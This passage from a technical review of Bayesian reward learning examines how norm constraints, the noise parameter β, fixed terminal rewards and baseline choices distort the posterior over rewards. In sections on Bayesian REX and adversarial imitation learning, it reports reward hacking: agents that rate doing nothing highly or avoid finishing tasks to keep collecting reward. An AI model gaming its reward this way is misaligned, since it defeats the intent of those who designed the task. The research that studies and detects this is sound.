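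| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 36 | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| Uniform | 64 | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| Uniform | 144 | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Uniform | 256 | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| Gaussian | 36 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian | 64 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian | 144 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian | 256 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

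With the Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate was better than the mean on both measures. With the uniform prior, the mean had the smaller weight error in all four problems and lost less value in one, although Choi and Kim write that the MAP estimate was consistently better. The choice of prior affected the weight error far more than the choice of estimate did. With the uniform prior, both estimates had larger weight errors than guessing zero for every weight, which would give an error of about 1.9 for 36 weights. A likely reason is that the simulated expert acted optimally. Under a Boltzmann likelihood with fixed β, flawless choices are evidence of very strong preferences, so they push the estimates towards the limits of the box.

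The Gaussian results are harder to reconcile with the theorem because the prior was correct. But an optimal expert does not fit the Boltzmann likelihood. The mean also came from a sampler that needed much more computing time to converge, so the experiment cannot separate the quality of the estimate from the quality of the sampling.

In a car-racing problem, the posterior mean and the MAP estimate were close, but their policies differed. The true reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0.1 for each step at high speed. The estimated weights were 0.96 and 0.32 for the mean, and 1.00 and 0.29 for the MAP estimate. The expert reached the goal in about 20 steps, compared with 33 for the mean's policy and 25 for the MAP policy, because an agent with too high a reward for speed keeps driving to collect that reward. For a slower expert, both methods recovered the right behaviour.

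Later papers have often accepted the case for MAP. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* repeats Choi and Kim's objection without discussing the reward bounds, and *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) calls MAP inference more accurate.

*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) illustrates how hard the mean reward can be to optimize in practice. It trained one Atari agent on the mean reward and another on the MAP reward, then estimated both agents' expected returns under the posterior. In one game, the expected return was 88 for the agent trained on the mean and 2,030 for the one trained on the MAP reward. Because return is linear in the reward, the optimal policy for the mean reward has the highest expected return, so the first agent's policy must have been far from optimal. The theorem gives no guarantee about policies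 that are only roughly optimal.

The best recent evidence on posterior means comes from Bajgar and colleagues, who used a Gaussian prior over rewards instead of a bounded box. They generated 100 random 8×8 gridworlds and gave the observer five demonstrations of five steps each, with β = 2. They used a sampler that targets the exact posterior. The policy based on the posterior mean reward achieved 75.4% of the possible improvement over random behaviour. A cautious policy, which maximized the average return over the worst 10% of the posterior, achieved 75.8%. They did not test a MAP estimate.

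The sampler's 90% intervals were also accurate, containing the true reward in 88.8% of states. But if an expert's true d is 2.94, intervals for d under a box with Rmax = 1 will never contain it, no matter how many demonstrations the observer collects.

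## What a unit-norm weight vector does to the posterior

A unit-norm constraint requires the weight vector w of a linear reward R(s) = w·φ(s) to have length 1. The user doesn't have to choose Rmax, but still has to choose a norm, a scale for the features and a value of β, and each of these can change the posterior.

### What "uniform" means under each norm

The usual prior is uniform over all weight vectors of norm 1. Under the L2 norm these vectors form a sphere, and every direction is equally likely. Under the L1 norm they form a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three. A uniform prior on that surface puts more probability density on directions toward the corners, where a single feature has all the weight.

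To see by how much, describe each direction by a vector u of Euclidean length 1, and let k be the number of features:

1. In direction u, the L1 surface lies at a distance of 1/‖u‖₁ from the origin.
2. A narrow cone of directions around u cuts a patch out of the surface. The patch's area grows with the distance to the power k−1, which gives a factor of ‖u‖₁^−(k−1).
3. The surface is tilted relative to the cone, which enlarges the patch by a further factor proportional to 1/‖u‖₁.

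The density over directions is therefore proportional to ‖u‖₁^−k. A single-feature reward has ‖u‖₁ = 1, and a reward with equal weights has ‖u‖₁ = √k. The L1 prior therefore gives a single-feature reward k^(k/2) times the density of an equal-weight reward. This ratio is 16 for four features and 100,000 for ten.

These ratios compare two extremes that are both rare when there are many features. Typical draws differ much less between the two priors. With ten features, the largest weight makes up 29% of the total on average under the L1 prior and about 24% under the L2 prior. The L1 prior is thus a mild assumption that few features matter, which may suit some domains. But Brown and Niekum, for example, introduced this assumption as a side effect of choosing the L1 norm to fix the scale of the loss.

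A prior can also depend on how the designer describes the states. If we replace two features with their sum and difference, a reward that weighted the original features equally becomes a single-feature reward. The L2 prior avoids this problem if the new features are divided by √2, but it still depends on units. Measuring a distance in feet instead of metres changes which rewards count as having equal weights.

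In the two-action example, each action is its own feature, so w = (r1, r2). Under the L2 prior, the difference d = r1 − r2 has the density

p(d) = 1/(π√(2 − d²)) for d between −√2 and √2

This density is lowest at d = 0 and rises without limit towards both ends of the range. Each equivalence class is a diagonal line that crosses the circle twice, so the constraint leaves two rewards in each class. For d = 1 they are (1, 0) and (0, −1), with equal probability.

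Under the L1 prior, two of the diamond's four edges run parallel to the equivalence classes. Every reward on the edge from (1, 0) to (0, −1) has d = 1, and every reward on the opposite edge has d = −1. A quarter of the prior probability therefore falls on d = 1, another quarter on d = −1, and the remaining half is spread evenly in between.

The table compares these priors with the box for the earlier expert who takes action 1 in 95 of 100 trials, with β = 1. The best estimate of d without any limit was 2.94 ± 0.46.

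| Constraint | Highest possible probability of action 1 | Posterior for d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box with Rmax = 1 | 88.1% | 1.80 ± 0.12 |
| L2 norm of 1 | 80.4% | 1.38 ± 0.04 |
| L1 norm of 1 | 73.1% | exactly 1, with probability 96% |

Both norms cause the same error as the box, but worse. The L1 posterior puts almost all its mass on the edge where d = 1, a value four standard errors too low. The individual rewards remain very uncertain, since r1 can be anywhere between 0 and 1 along that edge.

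### The norm sets the assumed noise

These limits on d come from fixing both the norm and β. With a linear reward, the log-odds of one action over another are β w·Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the discounted feature counts that follow the two actions. If w has norm 1, the log-odds can be at most β times the Euclidean length of Δμ under L2, and β times its largest absolute entry under L1. Multiplying every feature by 10 has the same effect as multiplying β by 10, so β = 1 does not specify how reliable the demonstrator is unless the user also gives the norm and the feature scale.

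A fixed norm can also tie the noise to the number of features the demonstrator cares about. Suppose one option beats another by one unit on each of ten features, and β = 1. A person who cares about only one feature picks the better option 73% of the time under either an L1 or an L2 norm. A person who cares equally about all ten has weights of 0.1 under L1 and 0.32 under L2. That person picks the better option 73% of the time under L1 and 96% under L2, though the observer has no evidence for either figure.

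Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much a wrong β matters when the norm is fixed. They used 10×10 gridworlds with tiles in four colours, and the reward was a vector of colour weights with an L2 norm of 1. They approximated the sphere of possible weight vectors with 1,000 points, which let them compute the posterior without a sampler. They compared three observers, which used β = 1 (a common default), a β estimated from a calibration phase in which the simulated person pursued known rewards, and the true β.

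When the simulated person was much noisier than β = 1, the default did considerably worse than the fitted value, which did about as well as the true one. The default still led to good policies when the person was more reliable than β = 1, but its weight estimates were less accurate. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise users who cannot estimate β well to underestimate it rather than overestimate it.

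A high β makes mistakes very unlikely under the model. If a person's choice is worth x less than the best option under their true reward, the probability of that choice is at most exp(−βx). For x = 0.5, this limit is 0.61 at β = 1 but about 10⁻¹¹ at β = 50, so a single mistake can practically rule out the true reward.

When the norm is fixed, the true reward does not always maximize the likelihood, even with a perfect demonstrator. Suppose option A beats option B by one unit on each of two features, and the person cares only about the first. The true weights (1, 0) give A an advantage of 1, but the weights (0.71, 0.71) give it an advantage of 1.41 and so make the choice of A more probable. Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a low β is safe with a perfect demonstrator, but they assume that the true reward then maximizes the likelihood for every β. The case for a low β therefore depends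 on the simulations and on the harm overconfidence does.

Fitting β helped even when the simulated people had systematic biases that no value of β describes exactly. When the simulated people were both short-sighted and overly focused on intense moments, the default β lost 37% of the possible improvement over random behaviour. The fitted β lost 11%, and an observer with a perfect model of the biases lost 5%. Fitting did not help when they were too optimistic about outcomes.

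In a study with seven human participants, a fitted β improved learning from demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the controls were slippery. It made little difference for comparisons between two trajectories, where people were close to optimal. The calibration requires people to pursue a reward that the experimenter assigns, so the fitted β may be wrong for their own goals if they care about those more or less than the assigned reward.

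### Letting the norm vary up to 1

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) uses a looser constraint that allows any L2 norm up to 1. It builds on the method in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), which asks people to choose between two trajectories and picks questions whose answers should rule out as many weight vectors as possible.

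Bıyık and Sadigh justify the constraint by noting that w and cw give the same preferences for any positive c. This holds for a person who never makes mistakes, but multiplying w by c changes their likelihood, 1/(1 + exp(−w·ψ)), where ψ is the chosen trajectory's features minus the rejected trajectory's.

Because the likelihood depends only on the product βw, shortening w has the same effect as lowering β. A uniform prior on the k-dimensional unit ball is therefore equivalent to a uniform prior on the sphere combined with a prior on β that has density kβ^(k−1) between 0 and 1. With four features, the prior probability that β is above 0.5 is 94%. Because this prior excludes values of β above 1, we can infer from the data that a person is noisier than β = 1 but not that they are more reliable.

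In the two-action example, the ball prior gives d the density √(2 − d²)/π, which is highest at d = 0, where the sphere prior's density is lowest. The prior probability that |d| is below 1 is 82% for the ball and 50% for the sphere. Both priors are uniform over directions, so they differ only in the lengths they allow.

Bıyık and Sadigh could not have detected an error in scale in their simulations, because they measured success by the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the posterior mean, which does not depend on the length of either vector.

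### How much each reward counts in the mean

The norm matters even if the expert is perfectly optimal, so that the data contain no information about scale. Suppose there are three actions and two candidate rewards, A = (1, 0, −1) with probability 0.55 and B = (0, 1, 0) with probability 0.45. The expert has only had to choose between actions 2 and 3, and chose action 2, which is optimal under either reward. An agent now has to choose among all three actions.

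| Normalization | Reward A | Reward B | Mean reward | Best action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest absolute reward is 1 | (1, 0, −1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.55, 0.45, −0.55) | 1 |
| L2 norm is 1 | (0.71, 0, −0.71) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.39, 0.45, −0.39) | 2 |
| L1 norm is 1 | (0.5, 0, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.28, 0.45, −0.28) | 2 |

Only the size of reward A relative to reward B changes from row to row, as in the earlier choice between policies X and Y. Under the first normalization, action 1 is best if the probability of A is above 50%. That threshold is 59% under L2 and 67% under L1.

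Action 3 is worse than action 2 under both rewards, so the agent should never take it, but its reward still affects the choice between the other two. If its reward under A were 0 instead of −1, reward A would be (1, 0, 0), all three normalizations would leave it unchanged, and action 1 would be best in every row. Under L1 or L2, making a bad action worse shrinks the differences between the other actions' rewards.

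Ramachandran and Amir's theorem about the posterior mean does not determine which row is right. The selected action in each row minimizes the expected loss, but the size of a loss depends on the normalization, which is assumed in the theorem.

If the expert is noisy and β is known, the expert's error rate is evidence about the reward's scale, and therefore about how much each reward should count, but fixing the weight vector's norm discards this evidence.

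A user who already has posterior samples can check whether the choice of norm affects the recommended policy. Brown and Niekum describe estimating the mean reward by averaging the sampled weight vectors. Rescaling all the vectors to unit length under a different norm before averaging takes almost no computation. If the recommended policy changes, the demonstrations alone do not determine it.

### Bayesian REX

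Bayesian REX made this kind of inference practical for video games. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, start from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. The method has four steps:

1. Train a neural network on the demonstrations to compress the game screen into 64 features, and then freeze it.
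2. Add up the features along each trajectory to get a vector Φ. The trajectory's return under weights w is w·Φ.
3. Propose new weights by adding Gaussian noise to the current ones and dividing the result by its L2 norm.
4. Accept or reject the proposal according to how well it predicts the rankings. The probability that trajectory j ranks above trajectory i is exp(β w·Φj) / (exp(β w·Φi) + exp(β w·Φj)), with β = 1.

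In step 3, a move from one weight vector to another is as likely as the reverse move, so the sampler targets a uniform prior on the L2 sphere. It doesn't need to solve for an optimal policy. With 12 demonstrations, which give 66 ranked pairs, it produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, while standard Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours to produce one sample.

Agents trained on the posterior mean reward outscored the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the mean reward led to an average score of 5,505, compared with 1,332 for the best demonstration. (The paper's main results and its appendix print the same scores with the labels for the mean and MAP rewards swapped, so they do not show which estimate was better.)

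β = 1 has a very different effect here than in the two-action example, because Φ sums features over hundreds or thousands of frames. In Beam Rider, two of the test policies had mean predicted returns of 22.7 and 45.5. Under the mean reward, the odds that a ranking favours the second are about 8 billion to one, so a ranking of two trajectories with these returns is practically free of error under the model.

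Brown and colleagues used β = 50 when comparing methods in small gridworlds. Standard Bayesian IRL had an average policy loss of 0.006 with 30 optimal demonstrations but 3.16 with 30 random trajectories, hardly better than its 3.51 with two. Random behaviour carries no information about the reward, so with the correct β of 0 the posterior would have equalled the prior. At β = 50, the method treated random moves as nearly optimal choices. Bayesian REX also had a loss of 0.006 with 30 random trajectories, because it was given their ranking.

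### The requirement on the worst demonstration

Bayesian REX also requires the lowest-ranked demonstration to have a non-negative return. The printed formula requires an exponential to be negative, which is impossible, but the text states the constraint clearly. Brown and colleagues added it to make the learned rewards work well in reinforcement learning. They argue that it only shifts the returns, because the ranking likelihood is "invariant to affine transformations of the rewards", meaning shifts and changes of scale.

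Adding 10 to the returns of both trajectories does not change the likelihood, because the shift cancels. A constant added to the reward of every frame cancels only if the trajectories are equally long. Rescaling the returns does change the likelihood, because β is fixed.

The worst demonstration must have a positive return. Because the reward is w·φ(s) with no separate constant, the sampler cannot meet this requirement by raising all returns by the same amount and can only reject weight vectors. If w gives the worst demonstration a positive return, −w gives it a negative one, so the requirement removes exactly half of the sphere.

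Which half the requirement removes can matter. Suppose there were only two features, enemies hit and frames survived, and the worst demonstration hit 2 enemies in 500 frames. Its return is 2w1 + 500w2, so the requirement rules out almost all negative weights on survival. A positive weight on survival can give a long, useless game a high return.

### The policy that does nothing

Brown and colleagues tested for this problem by comparing a "no-op" policy, which never presses a button, with policies A to D, which they had trained for increasing lengths of time on the real game score. The table shows the Beam Rider results. The 5th percentile is the return that a policy exceeds with 95% posterior probability.

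| Policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score | Frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| No-op | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

The no-op policy had the highest mean return but by far the lowest 5th-percentile return. Brown and colleagues suggest that bounds like the 5th percentile could help detect reward hacking, where an agent exploits flaws in a learned reward.

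However, the bound partly reflects how long a game lasts. Under a uniform prior on the L2 sphere with 64 features, the standard deviation of a policy's return is the Euclidean norm of its feature totals, Φ, divided by 8. The no-op game lasted 34 times as long as policy D's, so its feature totals could be far larger, and the rankings constrained the weights only in directions where the demonstrations differed.

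The results are less encouraging for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks. In this table, "MAP" is a policy trained on the MAP reward, and the no-op policy never releases the ball. The last two columns show the posterior after Brown and colleagues added one game played by the MAP policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one played by the no-op policy, ranked below them.

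| Policy | True score | Mean return | 5th percentile | Mean after new rankings | 5th percentile after new rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| MAP | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| No-op | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

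Before two new rankings were added, the 5th-percentile bound placed the no-op policy above A and far above the MAP policy, even though the MAP policy was easily the best. The MAP policy's bound was low because the policy differed from the demonstrations, the best of which had scored only 32. Adding the two rankings corrected both errors without changing the norm.

The new no-op return also conflicts with the requirement that every sampled reward give the worst demonstration a non-negative return. The no-op game now ranked last, but the policy's mean return was −5.0. The second run apparently did not apply the requirement to the new game, because the requirement would have ruled out a negative return for doing nothing.

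A cleaner test used four human games of Beam Rider, each 1,000 frames long. One player played well, one played badly, one only pretended to play, and one flew into enemy fire. Their game scores were 1,092, 396, 176 and 0, and both the mean return and the 5th percentile ranked them in that order. With length held constant, the posterior did distinguish good play from bad, at least in this small sample.

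### Inferring β together with the weights

More recent methods fix the norm but estimate the noise level. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies two-player zero-sum games. Both players choose noisily with an unknown temperature τ, the inverse of β, so observed play determines only the ratio of the weights to τ.

Virk and colleagues estimate this ratio by least squares and then choose τ so that the weights have an L2 norm of 1. If the true norm is 5, the estimates of τ and of the weights are both too small by a factor of 5, but the direction of the weights is unaffected. For a single best estimate, the norm therefore only sets the units. In simulations, the error in direction stayed low when the assumed norm was between a tenth and ten times the true norm.

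In a Bayesian method, the choice of norm still affects the prior on βw, the product that the data can reveal. Two cases have simple forms:

- If w is uniform on the L2 sphere and β has a chi distribution with k degrees of freedom, the entries of βw are independent standard normal variables.
- If w is uniform on the L1 surface and β has a Gamma(k, 1) distribution, the entries of βw are independent Laplace variables.

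Choosing between L2 and L1 then amounts to choosing between two of the priors that Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, applied to weights instead of states. Neither prior sets an upper limit on how reliable the expert can be.

A user can also drop the unit-norm constraint and put such a prior on the reward's parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) keeps a Gaussian distribution over a few directions in a neural network's parameters and updates it after each answer. Bajgar and colleagues use a Gaussian prior with a fixed β. In both cases the data can increase the size of the reward, but the width of the Gaussian still determines how strong a preference the observer initially expects.

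Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, infer both quantities to personalize language models. They start with a set of models, each trained for a different quality such as accuracy or brevity, and use choices between pairs of outputs to estimate how much a user values each quality. The weights have a Dirichlet prior and so sum to 1. Shen and colleagues scale the differences between outputs so that, with τ fixed at 1, the log-odds would always stay between −1 and 1. They therefore give τ its own prior, with a median of 2.

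After 100 choices by simulated users, the personalized models beat an equal mixture in 92% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories. Removing the priors and fitting by maximum likelihood often produced outputs that the users liked better. In simulations that drew users from the model's own prior, the 90% intervals for the weights divided by τ contained the true values about 89% of the time, with either 10 or 25 choices.

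Shen and colleagues use the posterior mean of the normalized weights as the proportions in which to mix the models. Proportions must sum to 1, so the constraint here does more than fix the scale. An agent that only needs to choose actions could average βw instead. That average does not depend on which norm separates β from w, as long as the prior on βw stays the same. Averaging βw is also a choice about how to compare rewards, because it gives more weight to rewards under which the person's preferences are strong relative to their noise.

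## What a fixed terminal or baseline reward does to the posterior

In the economists' examples, a baseline constraint sets a reward to zero when its true value is not zero. A zero chosen only by convention can also change the posterior, because users usually combine it with a prior that treats the remaining rewards as independent and symmetric around zero.

### The sign of a per-step reward

Many tasks end, for example when a robot reaches its goal or a player loses a game. Researchers can describe these tasks with the same equations as endless processes by adding an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end and never leaves. The agent earns a reward r_end on every later step, usually set to 0.

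Suppose an agent can either continue, which earns r and leaves it facing the same choice, or stop, which earns r_end on this step and every later one. If γ = 0.9, r = 0.1 and r_end = 0, continuing forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 and stopping is worth 0. A Boltzmann expert with β = 1 then continues 73% of the time. If r = −0.1 and r_end = −0.2, continuing is worth −1 and stopping is worth −2, so the expert behaves the same way. Behaviour depends only on r − r_end. Setting r_end to zero removes the freedom to add a constant to every reward, and a positive r then means only that continuing is better than stopping.

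Fixing r_end = 0 also makes the posterior for r look precise. If the expert continues in 73 of 100 trials, the posterior for r is 0.10 ± 0.02 with r_end fixed at 0, but about 0.05 ± 0.71 with independent standard normal priors on r and r_end.

Combined with a box constraint, fixing the reward for stopping at zero limits how strongly the expert can prefer to stop. If r lies between −1 and 1, continuing can be worth up to 10 more than stopping. Stopping can be worth at most 1 more than continuing, because an agent that continues by mistake can stop at the next step. With β = 1, the model can assign a probability of up to 99.995% to continuing but at most 73% to stopping. An expert who stops more often than that would concentrate the posterior near r = −1.

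Fixing the terminal reward at zero doesn't restrict the preferences a reward function can express, as long as the reward for the last action can take any value. Suppose a person earns 0.5 on every step after finishing a task, with a discount factor of 0.9. Shaping can lower this reward to zero if it also adds 0.9 × 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5 to the reward for the action that finishes the task. A box with Rmax = 1 rules out a reward that large. So does making the reward depend only on the current state, because the last action then can't have its own reward.

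### Evidence from imitation learning

Experiments on adversarial imitation learning measure the effect of fixing the terminal reward at zero while restricting all other rewards to one sign. The best-known version, GAIL, is not Bayesian. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than from the learning agent, and it gives the agent more reward for actions with higher D. The reward is commonly either −log(1 − D), which is always positive, or log D, which is always negative. Rewards stop when the episode ends, so the terminal reward is zero.

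In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues argue that this combination acts as a hidden prior. They froze an untrained classifier at D = 0.5, so the agent earned 0.69 on every step whatever it did. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it gets into a bad pose, the agent scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score. It had seen no demonstrations, but the positive reward alone taught it to stay upright, and it beat an agent trained to copy the expert's actions.

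The same formula failed when the task was to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm the task of reaching for a block or pushing one block next to another. With 600 human demonstrations and a trained classifier, the agent completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, explain such failures with an idealized classifier that gives a reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other. An agent that finishes the task receives 1 for the last action and nothing afterwards. An agent that alternates a wrong action with a right one receives 1 on every second step forever, which is worth γ/(1 − γ²), or 4.7 at γ = 0.9. This is more than the value of finishing whenever γ is above 0.618.

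They then trained agents in five gridworlds. In Empty and DoorKey, the agent can end the episode early only by completing the task. In the other three, it can also end the episode by failing, for example by opening the wrong door or touching lava. The table shows how often the agents succeeded.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
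| Always positive, learned | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always positive, constant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative, learned | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Always negative, constant | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned terminal reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Either sign, learned | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With a constant negative reward and no demonstrations, an agent solved Empty every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop losing reward. In GoToDoor, it did little better than the 25% it would get by opening the nearest of the four doors.

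The "learned terminal reward" row shows Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy. They mark the absorbing state with an extra input, so the classifier can learn whether the expert's episodes end there and reward the agent accordingly. This worked on the robot arm. Jena and colleagues object that a single absorbing state cannot distinguish success from failure. Their results fit this explanation, but they tested their own version of the method and used only three random seeds.

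Their preferred reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. It performed best, but all five tasks require the agent to finish, so the results do not show that it works when the agent should survive. Kostrikov and colleagues had warned that this reward tends to start out negative, because the classifier easily recognizes an untrained agent, and that agents may therefore learn to end episodes early.

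The direction of the bias can depend on implementation details that a user would not notice. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave et al., 2020) includes two small tasks that differ only in whether every step earns +1 or −1. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert when steps earned +1 and did worse than random when steps earned −1. A third implementation succeeded on the −1 task and failed on the +1 task.

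*LS-IQ* (2023) calculates the terminal value directly as r_end/(1 − γ), where r_end is the highest possible reward for the expert's absorbing state and the lowest for the agent's. Kostrikov and colleagues had earlier found direct calculation much less stable than learning the value step by step.

Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, keep the terminal reward at zero and choose the sign of the other rewards by hand. They fine-tune robots with a reward proportional to the log-probability of an action under a policy that copies the expert, minus its log-probability under a uniform policy. This reward is positive for the expert's actions, so a robot could earn more by never completing its task. To keep every reward negative, they subtract the largest reward found in the demonstrations and clip the result. The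 original reward is a shaped version of the expert's, but subtracting a constant while the terminal reward stays at zero is not shaping and adds the assumption that finishing sooner is better, which was true of their tasks. On a threading task, the method raised the success rate from 14% to 92%, though they did not test how much the shift contributed.

Comparisons between short pieces of behaviour can also fail to determine the sign of the reward per step. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers people who tend to prefer whichever of two equally long segments has the higher total reward, so adding a constant to every step changes no preference. But in a gridworld where each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal, adding 2 to every step makes it best to avoid the goal forever. The endless no-op game that Bayesian REX's mean reward overrated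 shows how much a small reward per step can add up to.

Comparisons can determine the sign if some segments continue past the end of an episode, because people then compare time after the end with time before it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) tested this with simulated preferences in 30 random gridworlds. Including steps from the absorbing state significantly improved one of the two kinds of policy tested, at every training set size except the smallest.

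### The prior odds of a baseline action

Suppose an expert chooses among K actions with no later consequences. The user sets the reward of one action to zero and gives the other K − 1 rewards independent Gaussian priors with mean zero. This baseline action is best only if all the other rewards are negative, which has probability 2^−(K−1). For five actions that is 1/16, whereas a prior that treats all actions alike gives 1/5. Each of the other four actions is best with probability 15/64, or 23%.

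The baseline is just as unlikely to be the worst action. The prior favors middle ranks, and the baseline ranks exactly third with probability 37.5%, rather than the 20% it would have if every rank were equally likely. Widening the Gaussians would not change these probabilities, because the baseline's rank depends only on the signs of the other rewards.

The prior also affects what the observer can learn from comparisons. Suppose an expert who makes no mistakes has preferred action 1 to three of the four alternatives. If all five rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, action 1 beats the fourth alternative with probability 4/5, because three wins are evidence that its reward is high. If action 1 is the baseline, its reward is zero by assumption, so the wins show only that those three alternatives have negative rewards, and the probability that action 1 beats the fourth is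 still 1/2.

The effect becomes extreme with many states. Suppose the baseline action, such as staying out of a market, earns zero in every state. Always taking it is worth zero whatever the transition probabilities are, so it is optimal only if every other reward in every state is negative. With 10 states and five actions, the prior probability of this is 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. If all deterministic policies were equally likely, the probability would be about one in 10 million.

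A user can fix the baseline's reward at zero without introducing the bias by using a correlated prior. The user takes K independent Gaussian rewards with variance σ² and subtracts the baseline's reward from all of them. The baseline's reward is then zero, and the other rewards each have variance 2σ² and pairwise correlation 1/2 because they share the subtracted term. Under this prior, every action is best with probability 1/K, and the choice of baseline does not affect predictions. In a problem with several states, the user can draw independent rewards and then apply the shaping term that sets the baseline's reward to zero.

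### Base categories in probit models

Researchers have measured how much the choice of baseline matters in the multinomial probit model, which can predict, for example, the brand a shopper buys. Each brand has a utility with a predictable part, which depends on its price, and a normally distributed random part. The shopper buys the brand with the highest utility. The random parts can be correlated, so a shopper who unexpectedly likes one brand may also like a similar one. Since only differences in utility affect the choice, researchers pick one brand as the base category and subtract its utility from the others'.

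*A symmetric prior for multinomial probit models* (Burgette, Puelz and Hahn, 2019) shows that the choice of base category affects Bayesian predictions, even though it does not affect the likelihood. In their experience, the main cause is the prior on the covariance of the random parts of the utilities after the base category's utility is subtracted, rather than the prior on the predictable part. In an example with three categories, the prior on the probability of choosing a category had almost the same mean whether or not that category was the base, but it was more concentrated when the category was the base.

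They compared all the possible base categories on two sets of purchases:

- **Margarine.** With 507 purchases of six brands, the predicted probability of buying the House brand at $0.20 differed by 19% between the lowest and highest estimates. The predictions disagreed across nearly the whole range of prices that shoppers had faced.
- **Detergent.** With 2,657 purchases of six brands, five of the base categories gave very similar predictions. Using the brand All as the base gave notably higher predictions for All at low prices, but the gap was meaningful only at prices below those in the data.

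More data reduced the problem, as we would expect of an effect caused by an induced prior. Burgette and colleagues caution that each choice provides little information, so the effect can persist at the sample sizes common in business and economics.

Their symmetric prior has no permanent base category. It works as follows:

1. Pick one category at random as a temporary base.
2. Draw the coefficients and covariance for the other categories from a standard prior.
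3. Give the temporary base whatever utility makes all the utilities sum to zero.

The sampler keeps redrawing the temporary base along with the other parameters, so the predictions average over all the bases, with more weight on those that fit the data better. On both data sets, these predictions fell between those of the ordinary models.

Burgette and colleagues also simulated 50 data sets, each with 750 consumers and six products. The symmetric prior predicted purchase probabilities better than the median choice of base category in 41 of them, and better than every choice in 18. The simulations favoured the symmetric prior somewhat, because they drew the true covariances from a distribution that treated all products alike. Still, this setup is much like the situation of a user who has no reason to single out a product.

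*Scalable Bayesian estimation in the multinomial probit model* (2020) found that a simpler change, centring the prior on equally correlated differences, removes most of the problem. Predictions were sensitive to the base category under a prior that shrinks the covariance of the differences towards the identity matrix, and so towards independence. With the new prior, two choices of base gave almost identical predictions. The change is the same correction as the correlation of 1/2 above, applied to the noise instead of the rewards. In Bayesian IRL the Boltzmann likelihood fixes the form of the noise, so only the prior on rewards needs correcting.

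### Certainty at the anchor

A user can also fix the reward of a whole trajectory. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, taught a robot arm to play a kind of mini-golf by asking people to compare pairs of trajectories. They describe each trajectory by a short list of features x and model its reward f(x) with a Gaussian process, a prior over functions that gives similar trajectories similar rewards. Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so they choose an arbitrary anchor a and set f(a) = 0. The prior covariance of two rewards is

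k(x, y) = exp(−θ‖x − y‖²) − exp(−θ‖x − a‖² − θ‖y − a‖²)

where θ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. At the anchor, both terms equal 1 and the variance is zero. Far from the anchor, the second term vanishes and the variance is 1.

Bıyık and colleagues' formula conditions the original Gaussian process on f(a) = 0. They write that this anchor "does not introduce an assumption", because subtracting f(a) from any reward function leaves every preference unchanged. Subtraction does preserve the preferences, but it produces a different prior from conditioning. It would give distant trajectories a variance of 2, because the uncertainty about f(a) would be added to their own.

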